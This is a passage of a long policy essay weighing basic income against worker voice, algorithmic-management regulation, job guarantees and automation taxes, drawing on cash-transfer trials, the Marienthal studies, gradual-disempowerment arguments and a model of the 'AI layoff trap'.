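The political theorist Alex Gourevitch belongs to a group that Keith Breen (2017), in *Non-Domination, Workplace Republicanism, and the Justification of Worker Voice and Control*, calls workplace republicans. Gourevitch distinguishes owners' legal powers, such as deciding where to invest, from powers that workers accept by contract, such as requiring drug tests. Managers also have raw power to demand things that no law or contract entitles them to, because workers can't afford to refuse. A basic income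 mainly weakens raw power. A driver who could afford to quit might refuse to attend the owner's rally for a presidential candidate, but the owner could still close the depot or buy new software without asking anyone.

No contract can cover every order a manager might give, and few people would resign over one unfair order. Gourevitch therefore wants workers to act together through unions, strikes and, eventually, democratic control of their companies. Strikers stop working but keep their claim to the job, so they can try to improve it. He fears that a basic income would encourage people to bargain alone. He also thinks that winning a payment large enough to threaten employers' power would probably take a strong workers' movement. These are good reasons not to replace unions with a basic income, but they don't count against having both.

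Workplace democracy can also produce domination. If thirty drivers vote to give every overnight run to the three newest, those three need legal protection or the means to leave. Stuart White, in *Freedom, exit and basic income*, distinguishes between mitigating, reducing and eliminating domination, and asks whether a basic income helps with each, is necessary for it, or is enough by itself. These distinctions resolve much of the dispute. Gourevitch is right that $600 a month would not eliminate a manager's power, but Taylor can still be right that it would reduce it.

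### Somewhere better to go

Whether a basic income would reduce employers' power over workers depends on what other jobs are available. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere (2020) argue in *Exit strategy or exit trap?* that workers can use the threat of leaving only if they are legally free to go, have enough money for the gap between jobs, and have a reasonable chance of a comparable or better job. A basic income provides the money but does not ensure the other two conditions.

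A modest payment would also leave many of the drawbacks of quitting in place. A worker might lose pension rights or health insurance, struggle to explain a gap in her employment record, or have to move away from the grandmother who looks after her children for free. Employers know this, so they may treat her threat to quit as a bluff.

Birnbaum and De Wispelaere add that a basic income could leave her worse off. Governments might pay for it by cutting benefits she relies on, or use it to justify weaker minimum wage laws. Employers could also find it easier to replace staff with machines if everyone knew that the state would support the people laid off. Any decent unemployment benefit carries that last risk too, though, and few people would abolish benefits to make layoffs harder to justify.

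The best evidence that a guaranteed income raises pay comes from Dauphin, a small Canadian town where an experiment in the 1970s offered low-income households enough to meet their basic needs. The sociologist David Calnitsky found that advertised wages and pay for new hires rose there, while advertised wages at comparison firms elsewhere did not. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere think the main reason was that young parents and teenagers worked less, leaving employers short of applicants, which could raise wages even if nobody threatened to quit. Those who kept working gained, but a company today might respond to a shortage by automating the jobs.

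Howard and Mathur (2025), in *Basic Income, Labour Power, and the Exit Option*, tested the claim directly by giving about 1,400 people in poor settlements in Hyderabad, India, monthly cash for 18 months, worth about a quarter of household income. Many recipients collected garbage. By the end, 95% were still in the same employment. The share of households working seven days a week fell from 55% to 39% halfway through, then rose to 46%, perhaps because people knew the money was about to stop. The study had no randomised control group, so some of the change may have had other causes.

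The cash helped recipients press for better conditions more than it helped them leave their work. Community organisers worked with them throughout, and in November 2023 hundreds of garbage collectors formed a collective that demanded insurance, a fixed monthly fee from each household and respectful treatment. Howard and Mathur think the organising was necessary and the cash helped by building trust. This weakens Gourevitch's fear that payments would isolate workers, although the same payments might have done so without organisers.

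### When software manages people

Under algorithmic management, software does much of a manager's work. It collects data about workers, scores them, and uses the scores to hand out jobs. In Italy, the food delivery company Deliveroo used a system called Frank to score its riders on reliability and participation, and riders with good scores could book shifts first. If a rider cancelled less than 24 hours before a shift, the system treated her the same way whether she was ill, on strike, looking after a child or tired. If she cancelled because she had flu, her score would fall, other riders would book the busy Friday evenings before her, and she would earn less for weeks, although no manager had decided to punish her.

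Software can also help end someone's job. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had cut off drivers its system had flagged for suspected fraud, with little real human review. And software can affect people before they have a job to leave. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool trained on ten years of applications, mostly from men, because it marked down CVs that mentioned things like a women's chess club.

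Marianna Capasso (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, argues that being able to leave a job and having a say in it are not enough to protect people when software manages or screens them. Republican theorists usually picture one master and one subordinate. But a delivery rider's treatment depends on programmers, customers' ratings, company policy and competition among apps, so she may have no one person to confront. If she leaves, the next app will probably score her too. Some job applicants with non-Western names even change them to get past screening software, adapting to a system they can't escape. Capasso says that a basic income replaces protection for people at work with protection from having to work.

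Workers struggle to challenge the software that manages them because they often can't see how it reaches its decisions, and because a system that lowers strikers' scores discourages strikes. In December 2020 the Bologna court ruled that Frank, Deliveroo's algorithm, discriminated against riders with legitimate reasons for absence. It ordered Deliveroo to compensate the unions that had sued, but according to Capasso the algorithm did not change. EU law classifies AI that manages workers as high-risk, yet it relies heavily on companies to assess their own systems. Some riders ride slowly to avoid being given distant orders.

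Capasso argues convincingly that leaving one app does not solve the problem. But even if every app works the same way, a basic income could help a rider stay in bed with flu and worry less about her score. Capasso's own remedy, workplace democracy, is also a form of voice, backed by legal rights, so hers is mainly an argument against weak forms of voice.

### Bargaining over the algorithm

Germany already gives workers some of these rights through codetermination, under which elected representatives share certain decisions with management. A company needs its works council's agreement before it introduces technology that monitors how employees behave or perform. If the two sides can't agree, a board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. Since 2021 councils have also been able to call in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense.

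A works council at the freight company could insist that illness and strikes never lower a driver's score, that drivers can see why their scores changed, and that a person makes any decision to dismiss someone. It could get these rules without anyone resigning, whereas if a driver resigns, the company may never learn which rule made him leave. But German works councils can't veto job cuts, so this one could have negotiated severance pay for the dispatcher without saving her job.

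Unions can do more if their members are hard to replace. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a rule that studios can't require them to use AI. Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, supports unions, employee ownership and bargaining across whole industries. She thinks a basic income alone leaves executives to decide what to automate while the state pays the costs. An agreement covering every haulage company could stop rivals from undercutting a company that kept its dispatcher.

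Automation threatens this kind of power as well. Howard and Mathur recall that early British factory owners responded to organised workers by bringing in better machines. The screenwriters won because the studios needed their scripts, and a strike puts no pressure on employers who don't need the strikers. If full automation made everyone as replaceable as the dispatcher, people would have to rely on the state to protect them from the owners of the machines.

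### A state that doesn't need its people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their people partly because they depend on them. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Dependence on police also limits even dictators, since officers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. If AI systems produced most of the wealth and did most of the policing, governments would lose these reasons to serve their people. Elections might continue, but officials could rely on AI advice that few citizens understood and use better surveillance to stop protests before they grew.

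A UBI would not prevent people from losing influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people live comfortably on such payments while the economy increasingly serves purposes unrelated to them. In a harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become too expensive.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this future with countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments have less reason to educate their people, because they don't need to tax their earnings. The paper cites a study by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two autocracies with similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 a person each year. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed desperately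 poor.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in oil-rich states spend on welfare when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to remove that fear. Norway used its oil money well, but it was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found any oil. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse.

Norway's example is more encouraging than they allow, because many of the countries where AI is spreading fastest are also established democracies. But the oil comparison may understate the danger, since even Norway still needs workers and soldiers. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very serious outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted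 progress in AI. If progress stopped at partial automation, the people doing the remaining essential work would keep some leverage.

### The example of pensioners

Rich democracies already support millions of people whose labour they don't need, such as the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Trammell and Ho say that no law of nature prevents such support from continuing indefinitely. They compare it with tax collection, in which each rich person keeps paying because courts funded by the others' taxes would punish anyone who stopped. Owners of robots could go on paying for everyone else in the same way.

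However, pensioners are in an unusually strong political position. About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with about half of those under 25. Most also worked for decades and paid into the system, so they and others see the pension as earned. Younger workers support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

The United States treats people without that work history less generously. In 2026 the average retired worker receives about $2,070 a month from Social Security. The main federal programme for poor people who are disabled or old pays at most $994 a month to a single person, who generally can't have more than $2,000 in savings. A 25-year-old whom AI had kept out of work would have a work record more like that person's than the retired worker's. The dispatcher would fall in between, with years of contributions but too few for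 a full pension.

After mass automation, people living on public payments might be the majority, which would give them more voting power than pensioners have now, as long as elections still decided who governed. But pensioners live in a country that also needs workers, where a government that cancelled an election would face strikes and perhaps soldiers who refused its orders. Their example shows that voters will pay for people who don't work, but not whether votes would still count if the country no longer needed anyone's work. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about soldiers and police is therefore harder to answer than their worry about tax revenue.

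### Which guarantee would be hardest to repeal?

Trammell and Ho rank proposals by control over capital, but how long each would last also depends on what a hostile government would have to do to end it.

| | How a government could end it | What might stop the government |
|---|---|---|
| UBI | Cut it in a budget, or let inflation shrink it | Almost every voter would lose money |
| State fund | Withhold the dividend and keep the shares | Withdrawal rules, and public attachment to the fund |
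| Individual shares | Seize the shares, or tax the dividends away | Courts, and millions of named owners |

A UBI is easier to weaken quietly than its alternatives. If a government kept a UBI at $1,000 a month while prices rose 3% a year, after ten years the payment would buy only what about $744 buys today. De Wispelaere and Morales (2015), in *The Stability of Basic Income*, find basic income especially vulnerable to changes in policy. They warn supporters not to rely on a constitutional right alone to protect it, since judges must either defer to politicians or overrule them. Temporary schemes are even less secure. Howard and Mathur's project in Dhaka, Bangladesh, was supposed to pay cash for 18 months, but the payments stopped after seven because the British government cut its budget.

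A fund run independently of politicians could be safer, but Birnbaum and De Wispelaere point out that it too needs lasting majority support. It also carries a danger that a UBI does not, because a government that controlled both the big companies and everyone's dividend could reward its supporters and ruin its critics.

Individual shares are legal property, so they would probably survive an ordinary budget fight best. But a company's largest shareholders could vote to keep the profits in the business, so small owners would need a legal right to regular dividends. Political pressure can also protect an income. Congress may lawfully cut Social Security, but politicians rarely dare to cut current pensioners' benefits. No legal guarantee would protect people from a government that ignored the courts.

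### What evidence would settle the matter

A country could test Taylor's view of work by phasing in, region by region, a permanent basic income large enough to cover rent and food. Researchers would compare regions with and without strong works councils and see whether employers raised pay, treated people better or bought machines. Taylor's case would be much stronger if workers gained as much without councils, but if they gained only where they also had one, Gourevitch and Capasso would have the better argument. Temporary pilots can't answer this, because people who know the money will stop have good reason to keep their jobs.

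The political question is harder to answer because no country has yet stopped needing its people. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, and that share would grow much larger as governments came to depend less on their people. But Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and remains a democracy, so a larger share alone would be weak evidence that people were losing political power.

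It would be more worrying if governments that lived on taxes from AI companies began to neglect schools, restrict protest or weaken the courts, while similar governments that still depended on workers' taxes did not. Trammell and Ho's optimism would gain support if AI put many people out of work and voters kept raising payments, even to young people who had never had a job. But if the pessimists were right, people would be losing the power to act on this evidence while they waited for it. That is a good reason to pass laws on payments, shares and works councils while strikes still cost employers money.

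## What people lose when they lose paid work

Even if no government could legally cut the dispatcher's payments, she might still miss her job. Whether money can make up for that is partly an empirical question. Researchers have given people cash and recorded how their work and mood changed, and have also studied people who lost their jobs, retired or won lotteries.

### What people do with a guaranteed income

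The table describes the main cash trials. It also includes Alaska's dividend, which wasn't designed as an experiment, but economists have studied it as one by comparing Alaska with other states.

| | Who received money, and how much | Comparison | Change in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | 1,000 people, $1,000 a month for 3 years | 2,000 people on $50 a month | 1 to 2 fewer hours a week |
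| Germany, 2021–24 | 107 people, €1,200 a month for 3 years | 1,580 people | About 1.3 fewer hours a week |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people, €560 a month for 2 years | Other unemployed people | About 6 more days of work in the second year |
| Kenya, from 2018 | Every adult in 44 villages, about $22 a month for 12 years | 100 villages without payments | Same total hours, more self-employment |
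| Alaska, since 1982 | Every resident, $1,606 in 2019 | A mix of similar states | Same employment, more part-time work |

In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied a trial that gave $1,000 a month to Americans who were 21 to 40 when they joined, raising average household income by about 40%. They found that the money made recipients about 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. Recipients' partners cut their working hours by about as much as recipients did, and for every dollar a household received, its income from other sources fell by about 29 cents. Recipients spent the extra time mainly on leisure, and the trial was large enough to rule out even small increases in time spent on child care, job searches or self-improvement. Their jobs didn't improve, although Van Parijs expects a basic income to help people hold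 out for better ones. However, recipients knew that the money would stop after three years.

The German trial was much smaller, so its results are less certain. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found that recipients were as likely to have a job as the comparison group, but the true effect could be a rise or fall of up to 5 percentage points. About 3% of recipients switched to part-time work, which could be due to chance. The organisers chose participants from more than two million applicants, taking only people who lived alone and had a job. Parents and unemployed people might have responded differently.

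Finland's basic income trial gave unemployed people €560 a month. This was close to the benefit they already received, but they could keep it if they found work and no longer had to meet an employment office's requirements. They worked six more days than other unemployed people, but the difference is hard to interpret because the government tightened the rules for that comparison group during the second year.

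In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly paid people in some villages a monthly income for 12 years and people in others the same monthly amount for two years. Abhijit Banerjee, Tavneet Suri and colleagues found that after two years, people in the 12-year villages had started more businesses, although both groups had received the same amount by then. Short trials therefore probably miss some of what a permanent income would do. Alaska's dividend is permanent but far too small to live on. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it raised the share of people working part-time by 1.8 percentage points without reducing employment.

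Many American cities have also run pilots. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, count at least 122 between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that assigned people at random and published employment results, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But an average can hide large differences between pilots, and many of the pilots were small. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes it reviewed, some of which had no randomly chosen comparison group. Such a group matters because people often join a pilot at a bad moment and would have recovered anyway. In the Texas and Illinois trial, incomes rose in both groups, so without the comparison group the payments would have appeared to raise earnings.

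### Gains that faded and gains that lasted

The American recipients reported higher well-being than the comparison group in the first year, but the difference disappeared by the second. They had spent most of the money, and Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* that the payments may not have made a lasting improvement to the recipients' finances.

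The German recipients' gains lasted after the payments ended. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, combined mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose into one index. During the three years of payments, recipients scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than the comparison group, enough to move an average person past about 15% of the others. Eighteen months after the last payment, the gap was still 0.36. Recipients saved about a third of the money, slept longer and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. However, their extra satisfaction with their income faded.

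Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the Germans benefited more because each of them lived alone and controlled the whole €1,200, while an American payment was shared by a household of three on average. Germany's health insurance may also have helped. Both explanations are plausible, but no trial has tested them by varying household size or insurance while keeping the payment the same. In Finland, recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group. However, only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey, and satisfied people may have been more likely to reply.

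The latest American example is a group of year-long pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area, funded by Google, that paid about $1,300 a month. The *New York Times* reporter Eli Tan, interviewed in Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), followed several recipients. A mother with a toddler took in her own mother and sister while attending community college. Other families went to a restaurant and ordered whatever they liked. Tan thinks such things made all the difference that year, but a few recipients' stories can't show how they would have managed without the money.

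None of these trials took away anyone's job. Almost all the Germans kept working, and Bohmann and colleagues think their jobs probably supported the gains in well-being. The results therefore show what cash does for people who have work or could look for it, but they are much weaker evidence of whether cash would satisfy the dispatcher.

### Marienthal in the 1930s

The best-known evidence that a job provides more than money comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed in 1929–30. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the village in the winter of 1931–32, when about three-quarters of its 478 families had no one in regular work. The team read household budgets, asked people to write down what they did each hour, and timed villagers walking along the main street.

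The villagers had far more free time than before and did less with it. Library loans fell by about half in two years, even though the library had stopped charging. Many men could barely say how they had filled the day. They walked more slowly than the women, who had also lost factory jobs but still had meals to cook and children to look after. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes one woman who longed to return to the factory, and "not only for the money". Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a timetable, regular activity, contact with others, a shared purpose and a recognised place in society, even when they dislike the work.

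But Marienthal was also very poor, and how well families coped closely followed their incomes. Families the team called unbroken had about 34 schillings a month per adult, resigned families had 30, families in despair had 25, and apathetic families had 19. Hunger and debt may therefore have caused some of what looks like the effect of idleness.

Later researchers tried to separate the loss of income from the other effects of losing a job, using surveys that follow the same people for years. The economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann found that when German men lost their jobs, their life satisfaction fell far more than the loss of income could explain. This is good evidence that a job provides more than money, but it doesn't show which of the other things the men missed.

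### A guaranteed job in the same town

In 2020 the Austrian employment service guaranteed a job to everyone who had been unemployed for at least nine months in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner paired the first 62 people by age, background and work history, and randomly chose which member of each pair would start first. The first group began work in December 2020 and the second in April 2021. The jobs included gardening, child care and renovating furniture, and paid at least the minimum set by collective bargaining, around €1,500 a month. Everyone who was offered a job accepted it.

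Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, surveyed both groups in February 2021, when only the first had started work. They measured the benefits that Jahoda had described, together with financial strain, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first group scored 0.68 and the waiting group 0.57, with a margin of error of about 0.08 on the difference. The workers felt more active and more respected. Their slightly higher scores on daily structure and shared purpose could be due to chance, as could the differences in anxiety and depression. Ahammer, Halla and colleagues (2026), in *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, likewise found no measurable short-run effect on health from another temporary Austrian job guarantee.

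The jobs also benefited the town. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to less than 1% of the working-age population. If the programme had pushed other people out of work, short-term unemployment would have risen, but it didn't.

Kasy and Lehner compared guaranteed work with unemployment, so their trial can't show that work is better than the same amount of money. The first group's income averaged €1,280 a month, 44% more than the waiting group's €888, and financial strain improved more than any of the benefits Jahoda described. The gains largely lasted into the following year. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), the version accepted by a journal, reports that participants' income rose by only €102 a month. If the gains lasted while the extra money was that small, the work itself probably explains a good part of them.

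Pay also affects whether people want a guaranteed job. Lehner (2026), in *What Do Unemployed Workers Want*, asked unemployed Austrians about guaranteed jobs and a guaranteed income, and randomly varied the monthly amount among €1,000, €1,500 and €2,000. Most supported both policies, and more supported the jobs. Willingness to accept a job was much higher at €1,500 than at €1,000, which is roughly the average unemployment benefit. So people who say they want the dignity of work also want it to pay better than not working, and fewer people might have taken the jobs in Gramatneusiedl if they had paid no more than the benefit.

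*Welfare for the 21st century* (Kasy and Lehner, Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026) recommends a basic income for everyone and guaranteed jobs for the long-term unemployed. Kasy and Lehner argue that cash gives people autonomy and safety but doesn't by itself give them meaning. Yet recipients in the German trial, which Kasy helped run, reported a greater sense of purpose. The argument and the result could both be right if money helps people with jobs do more with the rest of their lives. But the German trial paid young people who already had jobs, while the Austrian one employed people who had been unemployed for an average of more than four of the past ten years, so comparing them can't show whether the dispatcher needs cash or a job.

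### The same money with and without work

Hussam and colleagues compared having a paid job with receiving the same money without one, which the other trials did not do. They randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who aren't allowed to take formal jobs there, to three groups. One group received a job that paid a weekly wage, the second received the same amount of money without the job, and the third received only a small fee for answering surveys. The job took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, for two months. Workers walked around their part of the camp and kept a tally of what their neighbours were doing.

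The job raised an index of mental well-being by 0.21 compared with the third group. The cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could be chance, but the difference between the two effects was too large to be chance. Workers were also 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed. At the end, 69% of them were willing to work another week without pay, and most of those preferred the unpaid work to an easy activity that paid about $2.50.

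The most likely reason was status at home, since workers felt more valuable to their families. The job made little difference to how people spent the rest of their day, and Hussam and colleagues found little sign that meeting people or serving the community mattered. Their study is the strongest evidence that work can be worth more than its wage. But the refugees had fled mass killing, typically spent about eight hours a day idle, and had almost no other way to earn anything. The dispatcher would have a car, a choir and old friends. Two months is also too short to know whether she would still enjoy counting people after a year.

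### Retirement and lottery winnings

Few retired people are ashamed of not working. The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans as they reached retirement. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied with their lives afterwards as before, but people who retired from unemployment became more satisfied. Retirement hardly changed how the unemployed spent their days or their chances of being useful to anyone. The most natural explanation is that becoming pensioners freed them from the stigma of unemployment.

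That result suggests that a basic income could spare people some of the shame of unemployment, if everyone received it and nobody expected them to look for work. Evidence on retirement and health is less consistent. Peter Eibich found that retirement improved Germans' health, partly because they slept and exercised more. Andreas Kuhn and colleagues found that early retirement raised the risk of early death among Austrian men who had done manual work.

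Lottery winners have money without the stigma of unemployment, and most of them keep working. In a Swedish study, David Cesarini and colleagues found that winners cut their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, or about $1,000 a year for a $100,000 prize. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. Their mental health barely changed, and Bohmann and colleagues note that other lottery studies find that it improves, stays the same or gets worse. Unlike people whose occupations have disappeared, lottery winners can choose whether to keep working.

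### When joblessness is normal

All this evidence comes from societies in which most working-age adults had jobs or thought they should. The German trial paid 107 people in a country of more than 80 million, so it couldn't change wages, prices or what neighbours thought of someone who stayed at home. An American recipient who got bored could go back to work. The Kenyan and Alaskan payments reached whole communities, but Kenyans used the money to start businesses, and if machines could do everything, there would be little room for new businesses.

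Joblessness might be easier to bear when it is widespread. The economist Andrew Clark found that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy when more of the people around them were also unemployed, presumably because they felt less like failures. In Marienthal, however, nearly everyone was out of work, and most families were still resigned or worse. The villagers were also poor, though, and no researcher has yet studied a prosperous town where hardly anyone needs to work.

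Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that most Americans want the dignity and purpose of a paid job even if they don't need it for a decent income. But people surveyed today grew up among people who earn respect by working, so their answers may not hold for later generations.

### A trial that would separate the losses

Losing a job can mean losing income, status, a daily routine and the chance to contribute, usually all at once. A trial could separate the effects of these losses by recruiting people whose jobs AI had replaced and giving randomly chosen groups different combinations of the four. One group would receive ordinary unemployment benefit, and all the others would receive their old wage.

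| Loss | What the evidence suggests | Groups to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Income | More money helps, sometimes only for a while | Old wage as a grant, against ordinary benefit |
| Status | Becoming a pensioner helps unemployed people | Old wage as a pension for past service, against the grant |
| Daily routine | Marienthal's men lost theirs, but later trials are unclear | Grant plus 20 hours a week of classes, against the grant alone |
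| Chance to contribute | Almost no direct evidence | Grant plus 20 hours a week of useful work, against the grant plus classes |

The last comparison is the hardest to make fair. Neighbours might respect workers more than people who took classes, so any advantage for the workers could come from status. The researchers could add a group who did the same work, with the same title, on plans that software had already finished and nobody would use. If this group did as well as the people whose work was needed, contribution would matter less than many philosophers believe. The researchers would have to tell this group the truth about the plans, because believing that you are useful might be enough to make you feel better.

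To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a trial needs about 400 people in each group, or 2,400 across six groups. It should run for at least five years to see whether gains fade. If the old wage averaged $50,000, paying five of the groups would cost $100 million a year. The $1,000 payments in Texas and Illinois cost $36 million altogether.

A government could also learn how much social norms matter by offering the grant to a few people in some towns and to everyone in others. If people without jobs were happier in the towns where everyone was offered it, joblessness probably becomes less shameful as it becomes more common. But they would still live in a country where most adults worked, and they might still judge themselves by its standards.

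## Steering automation or sharing its proceeds afterwards

A trial comparing cash, status and useful work would begin after the dispatcher had lost her job. A government could instead try to influence whether the freight company replaced her. People who want to steer automation think society should have a say in what machines do. Others would let companies adopt whatever cuts their costs and then share the gains, because they think a richer country can afford to look after everyone.

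### Who chooses what machines do

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that the direction of technology is a choice, and that whether new machines replace workers or make them more useful depends largely on who controls the research and what they want from it. Economists study such choices under the name "directed technical change". Inventors work on what pays, so prices and laws affect what they invent. The economist Walker Hanlon found in patent records that when the American Civil War cut off most of Britain's supply of American cotton, British inventors turned to machines for cleaning Indian cotton, which was harder to process.

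*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes two hypothetical AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One would guide "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, while the other would suggest tests to a trained mechanic and do the paperwork. Both might keep planes flying, but the first would make a mechanic's training nearly worthless and the second would make it more valuable. O'Neill and colleagues likewise want governments to favour AI that people use as a tool over AI that acts alone.

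Liu accuses technology leaders who promote UBI of hiding this choice. She argues that if they present job losses as inevitable, the public can only discuss how much to pay the people who lose their jobs. She points out that Amazon's managers decide which warehouse tasks to automate, and that shops installed self-checkout machines to move work from cashiers to customers. Like Birnbaum and De Wispelaere, she fears that a basic income could encourage layoffs.

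Her charge fits Musk better than Van Parijs, whose case for a basic income doesn't depend on a forecast about machines. A manager's decision to automate also isn't necessarily a bad one, since some shoppers like self-checkout, so supporters of steering need a reason to think companies automate too much.

### Reasons to expect too much automation

Payroll taxes can lead a company to replace a worker with software that costs more than her wage. American employers pay a 7.65% payroll tax on most wages, so a dispatcher who earns $1,000 a week costs her company $1,076.50. If software that does her job costs $1,050, the company saves $26.50 by replacing her. Bill Gates complained in August that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" and wants to tax robots and AI tokens, according to *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle,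 2026). *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers extending the payroll tax to AI, but an AI worker's "pay" would be hard to define, so it suggests taxing companies' use of AI instead. Cutting the payroll tax would also remove this incentive, and officials wouldn't have to decide which machines were good.

Another reason is that some workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose the dispatcher earns $1,000 a week and her next best job pays $700. If software costs $900 a week, the company saves $100 by replacing her, but the country spends $900 to free a worker who would produce $700 elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at such well-paid tasks. They also blame the AI industry's commitment to building machines that exceed all human abilities, which they think draws talent away from building tools for workers.

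They propose nine kinds of policy, and the most practical ones rely on the government's own spending. Public insurance pays for 43% of American health care, so officials could buy or reimburse AI that lets nurses do more. A 2009 federal law offered hospitals money to adopt electronic records and penalised those that didn't, and within a decade the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10% to nearly 100%. Osmonbekov describes a House bill with a smaller incentive, a refund of 30% of what companies spend on training workers to use AI, up to $2,500 a year for each employee.

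The economist Joshua Gans objects that nobody knows what "pro-worker" means. Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology unambiguously pro-worker only if it creates new tasks for people. They regard tools that let less-trained people do expert work as a mixed blessing, because experts may earn less. Gans replies that teaching everyone to read did the same to scribes, and no one calls schools anti-worker. He adds that a technology's effects are hard to predict, so economists should first identify a cost the market ignores. The payroll tax and the dispatcher's $700 alternative both pass his test. The industry's commitment to building superhuman machines is harder to count as a market failure, since investors who share it may be right about what machines can do.

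### The layoff trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas identify another ignored cost, the spending that companies lose when workers lose their wages. Suppose ten identical firms share a market equally. A person does a task for a wage of 100 and AI does it for 30, so automating the task saves 70. The displaced worker replaces 30% of her wage through benefits or other work, so she loses 70. If she would have spent half of that in this market, the ten firms together lose 35 in sales. Her old employer bears only a tenth of this loss, or 3.5, and the other nine firms bear the remaining 31.5.

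Fitting AI into a business also costs money, and each further task is harder than the last. The parameter *k* measures how fast the difficulty grows. If *k* is 100, a firm that has automated 20% of its tasks pays 20 to integrate the next one, and a firm that has automated half pays 50. Each firm keeps going until the next task costs as much to integrate as it brings in:

- A firm acting alone counts a saving of 70 and lost sales of 3.5, so it stops when integration costs 66.5. It automates 66.5% of its tasks.
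- If the ten firms decided together, they would count all 35 of the lost sales and stop when integration cost 35. They would automate 35%.

With *N* firms, the gap between the two percentages is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, or 31.5 percentage points here. A monopoly would have no gap, because it would bear the whole loss itself. The gap widens as the number of firms grows. Cheaper AI raises both percentages by the same amount. If AI does a task better as well as more cheaply, the gap grows, because each firm also hopes to take customers from the others.

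Automating too many tasks hurts owners as well as workers. Automating 35% of tasks raises profit by about 6.1 a task, averaged over all tasks, while automating 66.5% raises it by only 1.2. But a promise among the firms to automate less wouldn't hold, because if nine of them stopped at 35%, the tenth would still earn about 5 more a task by automating 66.5%.

Falk and Tsoukalas would charge a tax of 31.5 for each automated task, equal to the sales that other firms lose. A firm would then gain 70, less 31.5 in tax and 3.5 in its own lost sales, and would stop automating at 35%. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed making people pay for the costs they impose on others.

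A basic income doesn't change whether a firm automates another task, because it adds the same amount to the firm's sales either way. Automating the task still saves 70 and costs the firm 3.5 in sales. A 40% tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, provided the firm can deduct its integration costs. The firm keeps 60% of any gain, so automation that was profitable before the tax is still profitable. Giving workers shares reduces automation only slightly. If every firm paid half its profits to workers, who spent half of that in the market, firms would still automate about 65.5% of tasks.

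The model therefore gives little support to Liu's fear that a basic income would speed up layoffs. The payments could do so only by raising sales enough to attract new firms, since each firm would then bear a smaller part of the damage. Falk and Tsoukalas add that money aimed at people who have lost their jobs does narrow the gap, because it replaces some of their lost spending.

The results are also compatible with combining the two policies. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a tax can change what firms do while a basic income supports people. Santens (2026) supports both in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*. He would let companies avoid the tax by giving workers a four-day week at full pay, lowering their prices or paying the people they displaced.

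### Where the missing money goes

The size of the trap depends on what happens to laid-off workers and to the money their employers save. The table shows the example with one assumption changed at a time.

| | Firms automate | Best for their joint profits |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 66.5% | 35% |
| Owners spend half their profits in the market | 63.6% | 35% |
| Laid-off workers replace 75% of their wages | 68.8% | 57.5% |
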